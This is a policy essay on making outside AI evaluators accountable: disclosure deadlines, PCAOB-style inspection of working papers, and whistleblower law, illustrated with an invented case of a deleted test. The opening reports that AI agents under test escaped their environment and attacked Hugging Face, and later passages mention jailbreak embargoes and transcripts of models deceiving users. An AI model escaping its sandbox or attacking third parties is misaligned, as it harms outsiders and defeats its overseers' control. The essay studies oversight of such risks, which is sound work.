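Accident investigations would be a natural place to start. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents and share what they find. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. The article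 mentions no deadline for releasing the findings of either.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated the incident themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses mostly on July 7 to July 13. The 91-page analysis came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 44 days after July 13, a short time for such a long analysis. But if evaluators and developers settle the timing case by case, readers can't tell whether the next report is late.

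Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited to publish the post partly so that some of the other parties could finish their own disclosures. This was a reasonable courtesy, and a deadline could allow for it. Without a deadline, the slowest party could hold up everyone else indefinitely.

### Extensions without end

Requests for more time can each look reasonable and still add up to a long delay. Suppose a finding has a 90-day deadline, the developer can ask for another 90 days as often as it likes, and the reviewer grants nine requests out of ten. On average, the finding will stay secret for 90 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 900 days. If the developer can ask only once, the average is 171 days.

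Extensions are common in medicine. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials that had official permission to report results late, which was about one in seven of the trials completed more than a year earlier. Many of these delays may be justified, since the law allows them for products that the FDA hasn't yet approved. A similar exception for unreleased AI models could cover most of what evaluators test, so it would need its own time limit.

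Some findings will need more time than the cap allows, as Spectre and Meltdown did. An outside official or panel could decide whether to grant an extension, since neither the developer nor an evaluator that depends on it for access should. The official or panel could then add the new date and a short reason to the public notice. Rare extensions do little damage to the rule if everyone can see and count them.

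### Findings that arrive too late

A finding can be published on schedule and still come too late for the decision it should have informed. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and its two reviews of the August report in October and November. A 90-day deadline could make such delays worse. If an evaluator reported a finding on the day it received a model, 30 days before release, the details would come out two months after customers had started using the model.

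The evaluator could avoid this by publishing its conclusion no later than the day the model goes on sale, and the evidence when the longer deadline runs out. A buyer might then read, "We found a serious weakness in the safeguards, which the developer has not fixed," without learning how to exploit the weakness. If the evaluator hadn't finished, it could at least announce which tests were still running.

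### Faster attackers

AI progress is one reason to set shorter deadlines, because attackers can find the same weakness sooner and secrecy therefore protects people for less time. If attackers would discover a jailbreak after three weeks anyway, a 90-day embargo mainly keeps customers from learning about the danger for the remaining ten weeks.

But attackers can also use published details faster, so publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack took considerable skill and work. AI has weakened that argument. Vendors told Silvanovich that cutting the deadline immediately could expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies with no chance of meeting it might stop trying. They also feared having to prioritize flaws with deadlines over more serious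 ones. She chose to shorten the deadline in stages partly because of these concerns.

Evaluators have more reason for caution than Project Zero, since anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt and use it immediately. If a developer misses the deadline, the evaluator can report that the jailbreak still works and how often it succeeds, but keep the prompt secret. This would embarrass the developer and warn its customers while helping attackers much less than publishing the prompt would.

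## Inspecting evaluators' working papers

A deadline can release only the findings an evaluator has declared. If the evaluator dropped an awkward result before writing its first draft, the only trace may be in its working papers, the internal record of its tests, results, drafts and judgments. An outside inspector with the right to read those papers could find the result. American financial auditors have worked under this kind of inspection for more than twenty years.

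### How the United States checks its auditors

A company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm, its auditor, check its accounts. The company chooses and pays the auditor, much as an AI developer chooses its evaluators. Until 2002 the big accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron, whose false accounts Andersen had approved, went bankrupt. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that sets standards for these auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

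Inspectors need a file they can follow. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard for working papers, requires the file to show an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job what the team did, when, what it found and who checked the work. The team can't fill a gap in the file just by explaining in person what it did.

Two of the standard's rules are directly relevant to omissions. The auditor must include in the file any significant information that contradicts the final conclusions. The file must also record disagreements within the team about significant matters, and a member who disagrees with the final conclusion should write that down. The auditor lists all significant findings in a single document, so an inspector doesn't have to search the file for them.

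The auditor must close the file within 14 days of releasing its report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the SEC, the federal agency that oversees the board. After the closing date nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. The auditor keeps the file for seven years, a period the PCAOB took from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The seven-year rule also applies if the auditor abandons the job or never issues a report. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be useful when a developer quietly withdraws from an assessment. The evaluator would still have to keep a file on it, and an inspector could count such files.

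The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. It picks some audits because they look risky and others at random, and examines selected parts of each. Firms have no say in the choice. Inspectors read the file, question the team and put any apparent defects to the firm in writing before the board issues its report.

### What the public learns from an inspection

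The first part of an inspection report is public and describes the audits in which the firm fell short, without naming the clients. The second part criticises the firm's quality control, meaning its general system for preventing bad audits. The board publishes this part only if the firm fails to fix the problems within twelve months.

Even then, publication can be slow. In 2011 the board released its criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from a 2008 report, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms.

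An AI inspector could adopt the twelve-month rule for faults in an evaluator's procedures, such as software that fails to save some test runs. The rule would work poorly for a result missing from a report, because people may be relying on the misleading report now. The inspector should also name the report, so that readers know which evaluation was at fault and can correct their view of the model.

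Inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts in the deficient audits may still have been correct. The rates probably also overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors look for risky audits to review.

Better evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from countries that refused to let the board's inspectors in. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.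 The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. Together, these results suggest that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news, though they don't show directly that the auditors reached the right opinions.

### The stolen inspection list

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a member of the board's staff, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Later a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff went back over the selected audits to improve the inspection results. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received a tip-off reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for its staff's cheating on training exams.

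A list of this kind is most valuable while the auditor can still change the file. An inspector of AI evaluators could remove much of that value by drawing the sample only after the files have closed and choosing the random part by public lottery. It would be harder to keep inspectors from hoping for jobs at the organisations they inspect, because so few people have the skills for either role.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. The PCAOB still sets rules, and its amended working-papers standard is due to take effect on December 15, 2026. A law on AI evaluation could require the evaluators themselves to keep the files, so that the files would still exist if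 the body inspecting them were abolished.

### What an evaluator's file would hold

AI already has something close to a documentation standard, though only for some tests. NAAIMES, a network of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, sets it out in *Best Practice* (2026). The paper advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any second model that graded the answers. It also advises them to label each run as debugging, development or final test, and to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

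The labels matter because an evaluator could otherwise explain away an alarming result as a debugging run. Records of discarded settings matter because poor prompting alone can make a model do badly on a test. But the guidance is voluntary and gives nobody a right to inspect the logs. It covers tests that software can grade, and leaves out studies of how much a model helps people, attempts to break its safeguards, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the detail on testing AI agents to other documents.

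A fuller file would let an inspector check for several kinds of omission and softening:

| In the file | What an inspector could discover |
|---|---|
| A log of every run, which the testing software writes automatically | A test that is missing from the report |
| Full transcripts and grading | A score that depends on ignoring cheating or refusals |
| Settings tried and discarded | A weak set-up that made the model look less capable |
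| Drafts and the developer's comments | A conclusion that changed after the developer objected |
| Redaction requests and the replies | A redaction that the public log leaves out |
| Reasons for each changed conclusion, with any dissent | A change that no new evidence supports |
| Requests for access and the replies | A test that the evaluator wanted to run but couldn't |

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's draft. The file would hold all this evidence, METR's first draft and Anthropic's edits. An inspector could see what Anthropic had changed and whether METR had a good reason to accept it.

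The developer may hold part of the file. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team inside Anthropic works in the company's offices on its equipment. If the team's notes and test logs stay on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic could delete them or refuse to let an inspector see them, so the contract would need to prevent both.

It would also need to make an exception to the evaluator's confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an internal rule that staff may base comments on AI companies only on public information. Staff who followed that rule couldn't answer most of an inspector's questions.

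Inspection doesn't itself publish dangerous information, but seven years of files would attract attackers. According to METR (2026), the attackers who probed its systems in May 2026 also tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. To limit the danger, inspectors could read files on the evaluator's premises without taking copies. As with lodged reports, a government laboratory could hold the most dangerous details.

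### Who could inspect

The British AI Security Institute and the European AI Office are obvious candidates to inspect working papers, since both understand AI testing, but both have financial ties to METR. It lists the institute among its funders and has a paid contract to advise the AI Office. When inspecting METR, either might be reluctant to find that it had paid for poor work. The institute also runs evaluations, so somebody else would have to inspect its files.

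*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. One reason it gives for closer scrutiny is that public information rarely shows whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings. The new body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and a government would have the final say over its standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026 (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

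The paper also sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the developer. These levels measure how well an evaluator can check a developer, so readers would still need the inspecting body to tell them whether the evaluator had reported its findings honestly.

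The colleagues who wrote the proposal with Brundage include three employees of METR and two of Apollo Research, organisations that the new body would inspect. Their participation suggests that evaluators would at least consider being inspected, although, according to the paper, most contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Inspection is still only a recommendation. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but they haven't promised to let anyone inspect the auditors' files.

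A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would instead have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and withdraw approval from those that did the job badly. In an early version, a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm from its model. The bill didn't pass that year. Such a defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. The attorney general would then need to inspect the certifiers' files, because a certificate alone wouldn't show whether the certifier had been lenient.

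### The odds of finding a hidden result

Suppose AI evaluation grows until evaluators produce 200 files a year, and four of those files contain an alarming result that the published report leaves out. An inspector opens 30 files at random. To miss all four, the inspector must leave every one of them among the 170 unopened files. The chance of this is

C(196,30) ÷ C(200,30) = (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.52

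where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. The chance of opening at least one of the four is therefore about 48%.

Inspectors can also miss problems in the files they open. If they have a 70% chance of noticing what is wrong with a bad file, the chance of catching at least one falls to 36%. If an evaluator has just one bad file, there is only a 15% chance that the inspector opens it. Random inspection on this scale would deter an evaluator only if being caught had severe consequences, such as losing its accreditation.

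Inspectors can improve these odds by looking where trouble is likelier. Suppose 40 of the 200 files have a warning sign, such as an engagement that ended early or a redaction statement that admits an important redaction. The table compares three ways of choosing 30 files, first if three of the four bad files have a warning sign and then if none do:

| Files opened | Chance of opening a bad file if three have a warning sign | Chance if none do |
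|---|---|---|
| 30 at random from all 200 | 48% | 48% |
| 15 with a warning sign, 15 without | 79% | 33% |
| 24 with a warning sign, 6 without | 95% | 14% |

Concentrating inspections on warning signs works very well if the signs are good, but badly if they aren't. Evaluators would also learn which signs attract inspectors and try not to show them. An evaluator that wanted to hide a result might stop admitting to important redactions, which would make its reports less honest and its omissions harder to catch. The even split gives up some of the possible gain to protect against these risks.

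Evaluators produce so few reports that an inspector could, for now, open the file behind every one, but the size of each file would make it hard to read in full. If a file holds 10,000 transcripts and 20 of them show a model deceiving its users, an inspector who reads 100 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about 1,400. Software can search the rest. NAAIMES suggests using language models to scan transcripts for cheating, with people checking a sample of the results. An inspector should use its own scanner, because the evaluator's could miss the same transcripts again.

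### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics of METR doubt that it is independent enough to check the companies it works with. When Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners in September 2026, SE Gyges replied in an essay that METR couldn't do that job, citing its small size and its staff's friendships with people at AI companies. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free use of companies' models, which would cost millions of dollars to buy, and Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

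Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the grant would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

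METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Its published rules are stricter than Gyges's account might suggest. Besides refusing AI companies' money, METR turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. But the summary on its website mentions the companies' employees and not their investors, so it doesn't clearly rule out the kind of funding Gyges objects to.

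Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that developers should generally pay evaluators a fair market price. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. Apollo has a commercial reason to please its customers that METR lacks, but a fixed fee for a defined job may create less sense of obligation than a valuable gift that the developer can stop giving at any time.

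Anthropic rules out equity for evaluators and also wants them not to depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets this requirement depends on how one counts free model access, which it needs for much of its work.

The AEF-1 checklist can miss past jobs as well as possible future ones. Bak-Coleman notes that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous four years. Other critics object to evaluators' beliefs and social circle. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and have long worried about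 AI.

An inspector could settle some of this dispute, because the file could show when a job offer arrived, who knew about it and whether a conclusion became milder afterwards. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would be a small inspection of this kind. But even a perfect file can't show which questions the evaluator never asked because it feared losing access. This makes Gyges's point about revocable access the most serious of these criticisms and the hardest to address through inspection.

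### Too few evaluators, and too few standards

Strict inspection could drive some evaluators out of the field. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The ones that left tended to do worse work, so their clients probably gained. But AI evaluation has too few evaluators to lose many. In October, Anthropic named only three (METR, SecureBio and Accenture) and said it was in early talks with several more.

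Inspectors would also have few agreed standards to apply. Cotra thinks that outside groups could usefully audit AI companies, but worries that people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. METR used to avoid the word. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called its work on them informal pilots.

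This objection applies strongly to inspectors who judge whether a test was any good, but much less to those who only compare the report with the file. An inspector doesn't need a theory of how to measure loss of control to find that an evaluator ran 12 tests and reported 10, or dropped a warning the day after the developer complained. Inspections could begin with these comparisons and expand to methods as evaluators come to agree on them. Starting narrowly would also burden small evaluators less.

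### Cost, and papers written for the inspector

Keeping audit-quality files would be a noticeable cost for an organisation of 35 people. Apollo could add it to its fees, but METR doesn't charge developers. American listed companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so auditors neither choose nor pay their inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments. That fund could also pay for the files and inspections, as long as no developer could reduce its payment after a report it disliked.

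Evaluators may also write their working papers with the inspector in mind, as they might with a lodged draft. They could add a neat explanation for a decision they had made for other reasons. AI makes this easier, because a language model can produce hundreds of pages of plausible reasoning in minutes. An inspector should give most weight to records that somebody would have had to fake at the time, such as run logs with outside timestamps and messages that the developer also holds. If an evaluator changed a conclusion on March 10, a note from March 9 about a new test result is good evidence of an honest reason, but a polished memo added to the file two weeks later is weak evidence.

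## Protected reporting channels for evaluators' staff

An inspector can check only written records. If an evaluator's director tells a colleague in person to switch off the logging for an awkward test, the working papers will look complete, and the register, the draft and the redaction log will all match them. But the colleague still knows about the test, and may be the only person outside the developer who would ever reveal it.

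A protected reporting channel lets an evaluator's employee tell an authority about an omission from a report without losing their job or facing a lawsuit. It can also reveal pressure that isn't recorded in any file, such as a developer hinting by phone that a harsh conclusion would end the evaluator's access. It can't show that a report is complete, because staff who say nothing may be afraid to speak.

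### One report from start to finish

In an invented example, Ana works for an evaluator in Brussels that runs 12 tests of whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus. In test 7, the model works out why a virus culture failed. After a call from the developer, the evaluator's director tells the team to delete the run. The public report describes only the other 11 tests, whose results are reassuring.

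*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's whistleblower law, protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. The breach can be in another organisation they deal with at work, so Ana can report the developer as well as her own employer.

It is less clear whether Ana has a breach to report. Since August 2, 2026, the Directive has explicitly covered violations of the EU's AI Act, but the Act places its duties on developers and doesn't forbid evaluators from publishing incomplete reports. Her case would be stronger if the developer had sent the AI Office the 11-test report as evidence that its model was safe. The Directive also covers attempts to conceal a breach, and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. A lawyer could argue that deleting test 7 was one of these, but Ana couldn't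 be sure that a court would agree.

She can report internally if her employer has a channel, but the Directive requires one only in organisations with 50 or more workers, so an evaluator as small as METR may not have one. She can also go straight to a national authority or to the AI Office, whose *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people "professionally connected" to developers and lets officials ask them follow-up questions. The office also invites reports on "activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report problems at AI companies and advised on the channel. The office might therefore welcome a report for which the Directive wouldn't protect her.

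The Directive protects Ana even without proof, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the law covered it. The date of the deleted run and the director's instruction would give officials enough to start asking questions.

If her employer then dismisses her, it has to show that the dismissal was unrelated to her report, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the Directive. She may reveal a trade secret if this is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest. Koivula and Koch warn that some countries have put the Directive into national law badly, and think reporting to a national authority probably gives the strongest protection.

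According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This feedback goes to Ana, not to readers of the misleading report. The office also prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so it could settle the matter privately. Ana can also go public with the Directive's protection if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

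### The same report in London

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers even where no AI law applies. They must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. If Ana worked in London, she could argue that deleting test 7 concealed a danger to health, even though no British law required her employer to publish the result. She would still need to show that it was reasonable to believe the model was likely to endanger someone, which is hard to do with one laboratory result.

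"Worker" includes many contractors and agency staff but generally not volunteers. The Act mainly protects Ana from her own employer, so a developer could ask for her removal from future projects without breaking the Act, unless it also counted as her employer.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Workers get it most easily if they report to their employer or to an authority on an official list, which as of 2025 included no body responsible for AI safety. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that another listed authority already covers. Ana would have to meet stricter conditions to be protected if she told the AI Security Institute, even though it would understand her report better than almost anyone.

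### California and the unfinished federal bill

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a model that escapes control. The definition describes an evaluator's work well and doesn't specify the employer, but the rest of the section, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers developers' duties to their own staff, such as posting notices in their workplaces.

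The bill's history supports this narrow reading. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in September 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final version also dropped a provision on third-party auditing, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

An older California law would probably protect Ana from her employer, because it covers employees in every industry who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. If the developer knew about test 7 and then cited the 11-test report as proof of safety, Ana could report a suspected violation. If the developer said nothing about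 the tests, she would have little to report, because the ban doesn't apply to the evaluator's statements.

A covered employee at the developer could report a danger even without a violation, but only if the danger came from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One suppressed test would rarely be enough to establish such a danger.

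California's attorney general would receive the report but has no clear mandate to act unless somebody has broken the law, according to LawAI. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year, so outsiders might learn that staff had complained but not about which evaluation.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI. The second category could include a lawful omission, such as when a developer suppresses a warning and releases the model anyway. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in a Senate committee in July 2026. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still asking Congress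 to strengthen it, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so it would stop Ana's evaluator from punishing her, but not the developer, which doesn't pay her. Volunteers would have no protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) proposes extending the bill to anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It also proposes that the bill bind any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract, whether or not it pays them.

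American financial law had a similar gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but officials read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects the employees of a listed company's contractors.

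The four systems would treat Ana differently:

| Law | Protects her from the evaluator? | Protects her from the developer? | Protects a volunteer? | Covers a lawful omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
| UK Act of 1998 | Yes | Rarely | Generally no | Possibly, if it conceals a danger to health or safety |
| California | Probably | No | No | No |
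| US federal bill, if passed | Yes | No | No | Possibly, as a failure to respond to a danger |

METR, the evaluator that publishes most, is based in California, so the third row is the most relevant to it. AIWI points out that an American employee can still use the AI Office's channel. However, the employee would have to rely on the channel's confidentiality for protection, because the Directive protects only people whose work contracts come under EU law.

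### Confidentiality agreements

A promise of protection does little for staff whose contracts seem to forbid reporting. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the employees because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

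Most of these laws override such contracts to some extent. *Article 24 No waiver of rights and remedies* (2019) of the EU Directive prevents any agreement from removing a whistleblower's rights. The US federal bill has a similar clause. SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from filing protected reports. The British Act voids such terms only in agreements between workers and their employers, so it might not help Ana if she had signed a separate agreement with the developer.

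These clauses apply only when someone reports the right kind of information to the right recipient. If the omission isn't reportable, the confidentiality agreement still binds Ana. Few employees could tell without a lawyer whether the clauses apply, and the developer may write the agreement to sound as broad as possible.

Evaluators' published promises, such as SecureBio's on redactions, mostly concern what the organisation will tell readers. An employee who saw SecureBio break its promise could cite a clear standard, but the promise doesn't specify where to report the breach. METR's rule limiting staff comments to public information is sensible for conversations and social media, but an anxious employee could easily read it as a ban on speaking to a regulator.

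An evaluator could solve much of this without a new law by insisting on a clause in every contract that lets anyone working on the evaluation, paid or unpaid, tell a named authority about a suspected omission. It could also repeat the clause in plain language in its staff handbook and name an independent lawyer there. Gitau and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the federal bill, based on a financial regulation that forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC.

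### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They worked for OpenAI, but the dispute partly concerned communication with an evaluator, METR, which had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more specific reason.

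Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

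Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. It also isn't public whether any of the researchers had reported wrongdoing or an omission, so the case isn't clear evidence of retaliation against whistleblowers.

SB 53 protects a developer's employees when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who tells METR that its draft is missing an alarming result may have no protection under SB 53, even though METR could correct the draft fastest. Adding approved evaluators to the list would fix this. Until then, a contract could name the employees who may answer an evaluator's questions and state that honest answers don't breach company policy.

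The case is weaker evidence about evaluators' own staff, because there is no report that METR disciplined anyone. But those staff depend on frank conversations with people inside the developer, who now have a reason to say less. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer may also have become more cautious.

### A right to report and a duty to report

Each of these laws gives Ana a right to report, and she can decide not to use it. American financial auditors have a duty. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an audit firm to escalate a suspected illegal act at a listed company in four steps:

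1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, the company fails to deal with it, and this is likely to make the auditor change its opinion or resign, the auditor reports to the whole board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
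4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

Auditors rarely report to the SEC under Section 10A. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which does investigations for Congress, counted 29 such reports since the rule began. It had also counted 919 announcements between January 1997 and June 2002 in which listed companies said they were correcting earlier accounts because of accounting irregularities. Some of that gap would exist even if the rule worked well, because many of the corrections involved no crime and an auditor doesn't have to report to the SEC if the company acts on the first warning. But auditors clearly missed or tolerated some very large frauds in this period, including those at Enron and WorldCom.

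People with no such duty sometimes expose more fraud. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had brought 17% of them to light and auditors 10%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that exposing the fraud had led to their being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

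Auditors may have caught so few because a duty gives them a reason not to look too closely. An auditor that never concludes an illegal act is likely never has to confront a client. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access would face the same temptation. A duty also needs a clear trigger, and "illegal act" would be a poor one for AI because few omissions are illegal.

A better trigger for the duty to report would be a published report that omits a result above the level the evaluator had registered as worrying. The evaluator would first tell the developer's board, then a regulator if the report was still uncorrected after, say, ten days. Individual employees would keep a separate right to go to the regulator, because the evaluator's managers may have hidden the result. In Ana's case, the duty would fall on the director who deleted the run, so only Ana's right to go to the regulator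 would help.

### Dangerous details in the wrong hands

A frightened employee may send everything to the first official who replies. The federal bill would allow reports to any member of Congress, but few members have a safe place to keep instructions for growing a virus. AIWI says three staff receive all reports at the AI Office, but even they may not be cleared to read such material. The EU Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in force, so an evaluator's employee who sent classified test results through an ordinary channel could commit a crime.

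The first message rarely needs to include prompts or model answers. A staff member could write: "The evaluator ran 12 tests and published 11. The missing result was more worrying than the others. I can identify the file." An official could then arrange for someone with clearance to read the file. A reporting form could ask for the test number and date first, and warn people not to attach prompts or answers.

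### False reports

An employee may accuse a colleague out of spite, or misunderstand why a test was omitted. For example, they might report that the developer made the evaluator drop test 7 when a broken script had actually spoiled the run. The reasonable-belief standard protects employees who make honest mistakes, which is necessary because few people would report if they had to be certain. The EU Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

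An official can easily check many claims about missing results against a lodged draft, the evaluator's working papers or the developer's record of the runs. It is much harder to check a claim that a manager softened a conclusion to please the developer, because the employee and the manager may remember the same conversation differently. The authority should therefore investigate before it names anyone, and publish a correction only when it has evidence besides the employee's word.

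### Teams too small for anonymity

An anonymous form offers little protection when only a few people know the information being reported. Six METR staff work inside Anthropic. If an anonymous report contained something only those six knew, a random guess at its source would have a one-in-six chance of being right, and a record of who had objected in a meeting could narrow the six to one. LawAI notes that companies could probably identify people who use their internal channels, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit them from trying.

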